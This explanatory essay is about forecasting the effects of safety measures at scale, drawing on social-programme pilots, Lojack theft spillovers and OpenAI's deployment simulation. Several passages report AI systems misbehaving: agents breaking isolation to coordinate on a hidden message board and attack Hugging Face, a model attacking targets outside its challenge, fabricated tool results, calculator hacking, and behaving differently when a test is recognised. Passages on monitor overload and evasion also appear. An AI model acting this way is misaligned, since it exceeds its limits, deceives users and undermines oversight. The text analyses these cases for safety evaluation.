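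World Vision's teachers raised pupils' English and maths scores by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The ministry's teachers raised them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Both figures adjust for how well the schools were doing before the trial. Without it, the effects are 0.15 and 0.12, which are hardly different. The adjustment is reasonable because the ministry's schools started with somewhat better scores, apparently by chance. But even the adjusted gap of 0.16 is significant only at the 10% level.

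Bold and colleagues looked for what caused the gap. The quality of the recruits does not seem to explain it, since the ministry's teachers had, if anything, more schooling. The ministry also had no more trouble finding people, as 88% of its schools hired a teacher at some point, compared with 86% of World Vision's. But the ministry paid its teachers an average of three months late, compared with two months for World Vision, and fewer of its teachers reported a monitoring visit (85% compared with 96%). Only the late pay had a statistically significant link to smaller gains in test scores.

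The other reason was political. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country without waiting for the results. The national teachers' union sued, organised a strike, and in September 2011 won permanent civil service jobs for all 18,000. The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but 38% of those working for the ministry said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of those working for World Vision. Teachers who expect a permanent job anyway have less reason to worry about whether their school will renew their contract.

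The ministry's teachers produced gains about 0.3 standard deviations smaller if they had contact with the union, and about 0.25 smaller if they worked alongside one of the 18,000. World Vision's teachers showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap between the ministry's teachers and World Vision's to the political backlash. This evidence is weaker than the trial itself, because contact with the union was not random and the interviews covered only 111 teachers.

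The paper attributes late pay and thin monitoring to working with the ministry at any scale, and the union's campaign to the programme's scale. A ministry-run pilot in 64 schools that had finished before anyone planned a national programme would have shown the late pay but not the union's campaign. This trial showed both because the government happened to launch the national programme around it.

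The government also changed the programme. In the trial, pupils gained most, about 0.4 standard deviations, where the teacher received the higher of two salaries and the school's management committee was trained to oversee the teacher. Scores also rose, by 0.53, where the ministry used this combination and hired teachers centrally. The national programme left out the training, so it most resembled a version with an estimated effect of −0.25 in the ministry's schools. Only four schools tried each of these two ministry versions, so neither estimate is reliable, and Bold and colleagues had no data on how well the 18,000 teachers taught. They do not conclude that governments cannot expand a charity's programme, and they cite mass deworming campaigns as a successful example.

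For the office agent, the equivalent would be a pilot in which the engineers who built the monitor also handle its alerts. They know which warnings matter and can fix a fault the same afternoon. If a contractor takes over at full deployment, with a manual and a target for alerts closed per hour, the safety measure will be different even though the software is the same.

### Forty thousand alerts a day

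Suppose the monitor flags 2% of tasks and pauses each flagged session until a staff member decides whether it may continue. The pilot's 30,000 monitored tasks would then have produced 600 alerts, or 15 per working day for each of two staff members. (Different people counted incidents, and they did not know which tasks had the monitor.) In an eight-hour day with no other duties, each staff member could spend 32 minutes on an alert.

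At full volume, the monitor will produce 40,000 alerts a day. Handling them at the same pace would take about 2,700 people, not counting cover for weekends and holidays. A developer who had budgeted for the monitor as software might well hire only 200.

The pilot's own figures show what is at stake. The monitored half had 36 fewer incidents than the unmonitored half. If every incident prevented came from an alert, about 36 of the 600 alerts, or 6%, were real, and the other 94% interrupted harmless work. At full volume, that would mean 2,400 real alerts a day among the 40,000. Let $r$ be the share of those 2,400 that staff still act on correctly. Then

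$$\text{incidents per day} = 4{,}000 - 2{,}400\,r$$

and the monitor's effect is a reduction of 60% multiplied by $r$. With 200 staff, the result depends on what the developer does about the alerts they have no time for.

| Policy with 200 staff | $r$ | Incidents per day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 15 each at random, let the other sessions continue | 0.075 | 3,820 | 4.5% |
| Review the 15 most suspicious each, let the others continue | 0.5 (assumed) | 2,800 | 30% |
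| Review all 200 each, at 2.4 minutes per alert | 0.5 (assumed) | 2,800 | 30% |
| Review 15 each, keep the other sessions paused | 1 | 1,600 | 60% |

The last policy keeps the pilot's full effect on incidents, but it leaves 37,000 sessions a day frozen, nearly all of them harmless. Customers would not put up with that for long, and the developer would probably respond by making the monitor flag fewer sessions. Some incidents would then get through without an alert, so the effect would shrink.

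The two values of one half are guesses. The pilot provides no evidence about them, because nobody in it had to judge an alert in 2.4 minutes after a morning in which 94 out of every 100 had been false. Ranking the alerts would work well if the monitor's scores separated the real ones from the rest. The developer could check this on the pilot's 600 alerts, but the result would be rough because only about 36 of them were real.

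The developer might also have a second AI model read the alerts. This may be the best choice, since it costs little per alert and does not get tired. But it replaces part of the measure that produced the 60%, and the two models may fail on the same tasks.

### Protected and unprotected cars

A spillover is an effect of the measure on people or systems that did not receive it. The pilot's comparison depends on there being no spillovers, because the unmonitored tasks serve as the estimate of what would happen if there were no monitor.

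Let $h_1(s)$ be the rate of harm among protected units when the measure covers a share $s$ of all units, and $h_0(s)$ the rate among unprotected ones. The direct effect compares the two groups at the same level of coverage. The total effect compares full coverage with none:

$$\text{direct}(s) = h_1(s) - h_0(s), \qquad \text{total} = h_1(1) - h_0(0)$$

The two are linked by an identity:

$$\text{total} = \text{direct}(s) + \big[h_0(s) - h_0(0)\big] + \big[h_1(1) - h_1(s)\big]$$

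The first bracket is the effect of partial coverage on those without the measure. The second is how extending the measure to everyone else affects those who already had it. Randomly assigning the measure to tasks gives an estimate of the direct effect but no information about either bracket.

Car theft illustrates each kind of error. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. American cars with Lojack carried no sign of it, so a thief could not tell which ones to avoid. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available and more modestly in the rest of the state, while rates of other crimes hardly changed.

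*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from NBER, the American economic research organisation that issued their paper, reports that for every three Lojacks in a central city, there was one fewer car theft per year. The arrest rate was three times as high for stolen cars with Lojack as for those without, and in Los Angeles the signals led police to 53 workshops that broke up stolen cars for parts. After Lojack arrived, theft rates fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark, although other things may have contributed.

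A pilot that fitted Lojack to a random half of Boston's cars and compared theft rates between the two halves would have found no difference, because thieves could not tell which cars had it. The direct effect on theft is zero, and the whole benefit is in the first bracket, shared with unprotected cars. Ayres and Levitt estimate that people who install Lojack receive less than a tenth of its total benefit. A city that relied on the comparison between cars might have cancelled a measure that was working very well.

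In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had Lojack, because Ford fitted it to new cars of certain models in four states from 2001 and its dealers advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, measured the effect using insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, from 247 thefts a year to 128. In states without the programme, the risk for the same models rose by 52%, from 42 thefts a year to about 64. So the programme reduced thefts of protected cars by 119 a year, but about 22 thefts a year, or 18% of the reduction, moved to other states.

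Using the uncovered states as the comparison group would have exaggerated the effect. Theft risk fell to 0.52 of its earlier level in the covered states and rose to 1.52 in the others. Dividing one by the other gives 0.34, an apparent reduction of 66% instead of 48%. Gonzalez-Navarro therefore compared each group of cars with its own past and allowed for local trends. Some other change in those years could still look like an effect of Lojack, but theft of these models had been flat beforehand. When he used only distant states as the comparison, he found a slightly smaller drop and the same displacement. That makes sense, because the increase was concentrated within 320 kilometres of the covered states, where the risk rose by 156%.

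He found no clear sign that thieves switched to other models, and suggests that they were stealing to supply a trade in parts for particular cars. But the estimate is very imprecise. For other models in the covered states, it is 298 fewer thefts a year with a standard error of 236, so the 95% interval runs from about 760 fewer to 165 more. An increase of 165 would outweigh the 119 thefts prevented. This group had nearly 3,900 thefts a year before the programme, so a small change in its risk could matter more than a large change for the protected cars. Spillovers are often hard to measure in this way because they may be spread thinly over a very large number of people.

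Lojack's second year in Mexico suggests that much of a measure's deterrent effect can come from uncertainty about what it covers. Ford paid for one year of the tracking service, and only 60% of owners renewed it. Thieves could not tell which cars were still protected, and the reduction in theft fell only from 51% in the first year to 44% in the second. A developer who cannot monitor every task might get some of the same benefit by monitoring a random selection and not revealing which tasks are in it, provided the people it wants to deter know that the monitor exists.

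Both kinds of spillover could have affected the invented pilot, in which each volunteer had some tasks with the monitor and some without.

- **Learning.** After a few pauses, volunteers may give the agent clearer instructions on all their tasks. Suppose the unmonitored rate would have been 2.5 incidents per 1,000 without this, instead of 2.0. The total effect of going from no monitor to 0.8 is then a 68% reduction, and the pilot's 60% understates it.
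- **Retrying.** Volunteers whose session the monitor stopped may start the task again and find that it now runs without the monitor. Suppose this produced 12 of the 60 unmonitored incidents. With no monitor anywhere, those 12 repeats would not have happened, and the rate would have been 1.6 per 1,000. If the monitored rate stays at 0.8, the total effect is a 50% reduction.

The pilot would record the same 24 and 60 incidents in either case. Assigning the monitor to whole companies or areas instead of single tasks would help to distinguish the two cases. The second bracket would remain, because a pilot that covers half the tasks cannot show how retrying works when no unmonitored tasks are left, however the developer assigns the monitor.

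### Agents that reach one another

AI agents can also affect each other, so the risk depends partly on how many are running at once. OpenAI learned this in July 2026. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, in experiments with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Isolation was one of the safety measures, since OpenAI writes that it intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation, though it lets them delegate work in some runs.

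At OpenAI's request, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had started communicating on an unauthorised message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so the count covers only one week.

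Tests of single agents could have given some warning, for example by revealing an agent's willingness to break out of its restrictions or to act against outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute's runs with open internet access had shown both, and also a small version of the interaction between agents, when later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. But an agent tested alone never receives a message from another agent proposing a plan and inviting it to join, so the test had no overlap with that situation, in the sense used for withheld powers.

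A tester could have staged it by giving one agent a fake message board full of such invitations. If agents joined in as often as those on the real board did, 700 times out of 1,200, five tests would have had about a 99% chance of catching at least one agent joining in. It is encouraging that testers can study some group behaviour with a few tests on single agents. But this approach assumes that someone had thought of the board in advance, and that fake messages would persuade as well as real ones from agents that were making progress.

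It is harder to test whether agents would find the channel on their own. Suppose one agent in 1,000, working alone, would discover a way to leave messages for others. A tester who runs 100 separate agents has only about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. Among 20,000 agents running together, about 20 would discover it, and the rest would only have to read what those 20 had written. Each agent's chance of misbehaving therefore depends on how many others are running.

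That breaks the independence assumption behind the rule of three. It also means that multiplying a pilot's incident rate by the number of tasks could give far too low a figure. At full deployment the office agent will handle about 670 times as many tasks a day as in the pilot, but there will be about 440,000 times as many pairs of tasks. The tasks in most of those pairs will never interact. However, the pilot had outgoing email switched off, and email is the most obvious way for one customer's agent to contact another's. Restoring it would add risky actions and connect agents that had been separate.

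Interaction also strains review capacity. A monitor that looks at one session at a time may find nothing wrong with any single message, so someone has to read across sessions. Redwood says that OpenAI shared over a thousand complete transcripts and raised its usual limits on model use so that investigators could analyse an "extremely large volume of data" quickly. The investigators needed this for a few days of activity, when they already knew there was something to find.

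These results don't give a rate for ordinary products. The agents were working on a hacking test, and OpenAI writes that the model behind most of the activity was a research model it did not intend to release. An office agent filing invoices has less reason to seek help from other agents. The weakness in the testing method still applies to ordinary products, because a safety case built from single-agent tests has no data on how groups behave, whatever the agents' task.

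### Watching and evading

People often behave better when they know they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Volunteers who know that reviewers will read their sessions may choose safer tasks and check the agent's work more closely. As with a pilot that starts after an unusual run of incidents, the 60% figure might still hold, but the forecast of 1,600 incidents a day would be too low once reviewers stopped reading the sessions.

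Bold and colleagues could check for this in Kenya because classes in the same school were due to have the contract teacher for different lengths of time, from zero to 17 months. If scores had risen only because the school was in a study, the length of time should not have mattered. In World Vision's schools, pupils who were due more time with the teacher did gain more, which suggests that the teaching was responsible. A pilot of a monitor could do the same by varying how much of each person's work the monitor covers. AI models can also recognise a test, which creates a similar problem for forecasts based on tests.

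Evasion tends to come later, because it takes effort and a small pilot offers little reward for it. Suppose a fraudster could, with several weeks' work, find a wording that gets a false invoice past the monitor, and that it would earn £1 for every ten users. With the pilot's 1,000 users, the trick would earn £100. At three tasks per person per day, full deployment has about 670,000 users, and the same trick would earn £67,000. The developer should therefore expect to see no evasion in the pilot, whether evasion is impossible or just not yet worth the effort.

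Australia has gone through this sequence with its whole population. Its Age Assurance Technology Trial examined 48 suppliers' products for checking or estimating a person's age, for example from an identity document or a face scan. The final report, published in 2025, concluded that age checks can be done in Australia privately, efficiently and effectively, but that no single method suits every use. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Parliament passed that law in November 2024, before the trial reported, so the trial could inform how platforms complied but not whether the ban went ahead.

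A teenager who helped test a face scan did not risk losing an account. From 10 December, that teenager had a reason to borrow an older sibling's face, enter a false date of birth or move to an app that the rules did not cover. The trial could measure how accurately a product judged the age of someone who cooperated, and testers could try known tricks against it. But the trial could not show how many children would look for new tricks, how many parents would help them, or how strictly each platform would set its checks when wrongly blocking an adult meant losing a customer.

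In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to under-16s. The rule therefore had an effect on a scale no trial had reached. But Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the figure must include many second or unused accounts and is not a count of children who left. Platforms can report only the accounts they detected, so the total leaves out a 14-year-old whom the software took for 17, or one who opened a new account the following week. To estimate how many such children there are, someone has to ask children and parents directly, and allow for some of them not wanting to admit that the child still has an account.

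## Forecasting full deployment from records of an earlier one

Unlike the developer of the office agent, a company replacing a widely used AI model has records of what large numbers of people asked the old model to do at full scale. Those records describe the old model's behaviour, but the company can have the new model respond to the same conversations before releasing it.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this method deployment simulation. They work at OpenAI and tested it on ChatGPT. The steps are:

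1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next answer.
4. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
5. Have a grader, another language model with fixed instructions, mark each answer for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of answers it marks is the forecast rate.
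6. Freeze the forecasts and the grader's instructions.
7. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

No user sees the simulated answers, so a bad one harms nobody. The people in the sample did not sign up for a trial, so the sample avoids much of the volunteer bias of an ordinary pilot. Some selection bias remains because OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out enterprise customers, its coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The simulation covers a single answer, so it cannot show how the user would have replied. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

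### Three sets of forecasts

The test used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each of the three later models answered conversations from its predecessor, which gave three sets of forecasts. The 20 categories of misbehaviour included disallowed content, such as harassment, and deceptive conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

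Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered them in March 2026, before the release, and revised them in April after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

The simulation did well at forecasting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among the disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got it right in 7. Three of that test's six misses were for extremist content, where the prompts drew no bad answers from any of the models and so gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. A developer can't know before a release which rates will change by at least 1.5-fold.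 Over all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold and, across the 60 forecasts, a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are nearly a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast would produce a high correlation. A tougher test is to compare the forecasts with one that assumes no change from the previous model.

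Against that forecast, the simulation showed no overall gain for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.66). In other words, if the simulation had no advantage, a result at least this favourable would occur about two times in three. A selection of the 20 categories shows both successes and failures, in incidents per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
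| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in the first three rows, and the no-change forecast came closer in the last three. To combine the categories, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by

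$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\big[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

where $K$ is the number of real answers marked for that behaviour out of $N$. A lower score is better, and for rare events a given proportional error costs more when the behaviour is more common. The 2.5-fold miss on fabricated facts therefore cost more than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. Relative to the no-change forecast, the simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on tool results, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall. With so much depending on three categories, the test can't show that the simulation is useless, but it gives no reason to prefer it as a general forecast of rates.

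The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. It also outperformed the difficult prompts in six of the nine categories where the team could compare them (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this last result as confirmation, because they reached it after seeing the outcomes and correcting an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse.

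Calculator hacking means using the browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it tripled to 35.2. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new failures. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search later found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment. That is encouraging, but the discovery was retrospective and involved one fairly common behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports this success and the 92%, but not the failed comparison with "no change" or the 21-fold miss.

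### An unfaithful environment or a changed mix

Such a forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example in its tools or in the software that runs the model. It can also fail because people have a different mix of conversations with the new model. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release on conversations from its own deployment.

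Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of some misbehaviour when model $X$ answers conversations sampled from model $Y$'s deployment, and let $r(X)$ be the real rate once $X$ is in use. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the full forecast error. The first fraction on the right compares the same model in the same simulator on old and new conversations, so it measures the error from the change in the mix of conversations. The second compares simulated and real answers to the new conversations, so it measures the error from differences between the simulated and real environments. The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

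The environment was responsible for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight. The team suspects the main cause was running the simulation through different software than real traffic used, and says it has since fixed this.

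The mix of conversations probably mattered less because people used each GPT-5 model much as they had used the one before. Rates varied from week to week under the same model, often by more than they changed between models. OpenAI was changing the model's standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

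A developer can estimate the environment error before release by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with what it actually did. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of 1.5-fold. It also compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 in the same simulator, so that any distortion common to both would cancel.

The office agent's developer would need the same precaution. If it updated the agent and replayed the pilot's 60,000 tasks with the monitor off, it would expect about 120 incidents, give or take 11, at the old rate of 2.0 per 1,000. A count of 180 would be far too high for chance, but it is 1.5 times 120, so a simulator with OpenAI's typical error could produce it even if the update had changed nothing. If the old agent also produced about 180 incidents in the simulator, the update would probably not be the cause.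 This comparison fails if the simulator distorts one agent's incident rate more than the other's, as it might if only the new agent relies on a tool that the simulator handles badly.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, opening files, running commands and contacting servers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to anticipate, and the files will often have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff.

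The tool simulator had access to the original session, so it could return the same result when the new model made the same call. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up past tool responses from other sessions, and read network services without changing them. To measure realism, the team showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

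The team had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and later models produced less convincing sessions. The judge picked the simulated session 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

Simulated sessions can look real and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so comparing their rates with those in real use provides better evidence. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates were close to the real ones, "just about, within error bars" in OpenAI's words. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation pointed to more severe misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the new model.

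OpenAI could not fairly check another set of forecasts. It had made them by simulating GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5.4, but then changed the simulation too much to compare them with what happened. A developer that wants to check its forecasts has to keep the old measuring procedure running until the outcomes are in, even after building a better one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, and Sol received 73 on the same tasks. Severe misbehaviour means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the tasks came from OpenAI's staff, and the company treats the result as a signal about internal use and does not claim that it measures safety among outside customers.

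### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition, shown or inferred, that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Replaying real conversations should make recognition harder, and Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Conventional tests |
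|---|---|---|---|
| A detector classes the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how others grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read each finished transcript. It relied largely on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real use came mostly from people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

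These figures show that simulated conversations look much more like real ones than conventional tests do, but not what the model noticed while it was answering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes this objection to the common method of asking a model whether an interaction is a test. The other two measures come closer to showing what the model noticed, but they miss any recognition that it does not put into words. A close match on all three measures does not guarantee an accurate forecast, since the detector can classify a simulation as real even when a badly reproduced browser changes how often the model misuses the browser.

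The match was also weaker for coding agents. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's sessions and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. This comparison is rough because several models produced the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so voiced awareness does not explain Astra's advantage. Unvoiced awareness could explain some of it, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

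Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises work by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who used steering (adjusting a model's internal activity) to alter this awareness. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found only a limited effect when open-weight reasoning models voiced awareness of being tested, while Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that voicing it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. It also cites a study in which models trained on documents about test design scored as safer without voicing any awareness. Because the results vary so much, a developer can't apply a standard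 correction for awareness to a test score.

Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which other language models simulated the internet. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly.

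Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence of danger. AISI does not yet know whether it did, according to OpenAI's system card. Even a model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong. AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions.

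### Public conversations and outside checks

OpenAI developed the method, tested it on its own models and used one of them as the grader. It registered its hypotheses and published the failures, which makes the results more credible, but outsiders can't repeat the main test without its private conversations. Using the same grader before and after release also hides some errors. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts both times, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both are half the true rate.

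Outside researchers can try the method on public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 by people who received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their conversations. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

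That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate. However, in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The sample contains little of the long, tool-based work in which agents are likely to cause harm.

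Outside auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, which the grader uses to judge deceptive conduct. Without it, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that chance could explain. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An auditor with public data could therefore roughly rank ordinary chat failures, but would need the developer's records to know how far to trust the ranking.

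### New abilities and very rare failures

All of these forecasts assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show robustness to a sudden, large change in what a model can do. If a chatbot gains the ability to make payments, its old conversations will contain few useful examples, because people had little reason to ask it to pay a bill. The old records lack overlap with the new use, just as a pilot's records do when the pilot withholds an ability. The developer could test payments safely with a tool simulator, but would have to invent the requests.

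The method also detects rare failures poorly. OpenAI does not expect its current simulations to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If the office agent had a failure that rare, it would still happen about once every five days at 2 million tasks a day.

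Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could sample more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correct the rates for the oversampling. This could make better use of a limited number of simulated answers, but only if the old records contain conversations that trigger the failure. For failures that arise from new abilities, they recommend other methods aimed at rare and severe risks.

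## Designing a pilot and widening it in steps

A developer who knows where one pilot fell short can design the next one to address those shortcomings. Economists have worked on improving pilots for some time, because many social programmes do well in a trial and then disappoint when a government expands them. *How can experiments play a greater role in public policy?* (Al-Ubaydli, Lee and colleagues, 2020) makes 12 proposals for addressing this problem, aimed at funders and policymakers as well as researchers. Better designs take time and money, and some allow harm that a more cautious pilot would have avoided.

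### Sites, staff and workload

In *A Practical Guide to Designing Scalable Evaluations*, IPA, which runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes how it chooses pilot sites. Ideally, it would draw them at random from all the places the programme is meant to reach. When that is impossible, it looks for sites that resemble those places. In one African country the budget covered a pilot in only one district, so IPA and the ministry used national records to find education zones whose schools were close to the national average.

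Average sites should give a reasonable forecast of the average effect, but they show little about how much the effect varies. A developer worried about variation needs sites that differ widely, including a small firm with no IT department and a customer who never asked for the product. Opower's first ten utilities lacked this variety, and most of the later sites fell outside their range. The drawbacks of choosing varied sites are that failures do more damage there and that, with only a few sites of each kind, the estimate for any one kind is rough.

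Staffing raises a similar problem, because a small programme can hire the best people who apply, but one 100 times as large has to hire much further down the list of applicants. Jonathan Davis and colleagues (2017), in *The Economics of Scale-Up*, suggest ranking the applicants, marking everyone the programme would hire at full size, and drawing the pilot's staff at random from that longer list. The pilot then won't have the best possible team, and its organisers have to recruit and rank far more applicants than they need. Davis and colleagues also found that the problem is smaller when employers are bad at predicting who will do well, because the top of the list is then not much better than the rest.

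Even typical staff can do unusually good work if they have plenty of time. In *Optimally generate policy-based evidence before scaling*, the economist John List (2024) recommends "Option C". An ordinary trial compares A, no programme, with B, the programme at its best. Option C adds a group that gets the programme under the constraints it will face at full size. The B group is still useful because, if the constrained version fails, the developer needs to know whether the idea or the constraints caused the failure. But splitting the same number of tasks three ways instead of two makes the margin of error on each comparison about 22% wider.

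IPA gives an example from Ghana, where community volunteers tutored pupils who had fallen behind. The results were strong, but the government found the hiring costs hard to sustain. A version led by the schools' own teachers was more feasible, and a later evaluation tested ways for school managers to support it. IPA concludes that evaluators may do better to test the feasible version sooner.

### Varying coverage and starting dates

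When a measure affects people who don't have it, the developer can randomly assign whole areas or companies to different levels of coverage. In the two-stage design that IPA describes, one lottery picks the villages or schools that take part, and a second picks the people in them who get the programme. The developer could run the monitor on none of the tasks in some companies, half in others and all in the rest. The developer could then estimate two effects that the original pilot could not. Comparing unmonitored tasks in the half-covered companies with those in the uncovered ones estimates $h_0(0.5)-h_0(0)$, the effect on tasks left out. Comparing monitored tasks in the fully covered companies with those in the half-covered ones estimates $h_1(1)-h_1(0.5)$.

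This requires a much larger sample, because tasks within a company resemble one another. Suppose there are 60 companies with 6,000 tasks each, and the similarity $\rho$ is only 0.001. By the correction for clustered tasks, these 360,000 tasks carry about as much information as 51,000 independent ones. Spreading them over 600 smaller companies would raise that to 225,000, but the developer would have to recruit ten times as many companies.

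A developer who has already decided to give the monitor to everyone can still learn from the order in which customers get it. In a stepped-wedge design, sites start in random order, a batch at a time, until all of them have the measure. Health officials in The Gambia introduced infant vaccination against hepatitis B in this way in the late 1980s, area by area over about four years. A simple analysis fits

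$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_t + \theta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

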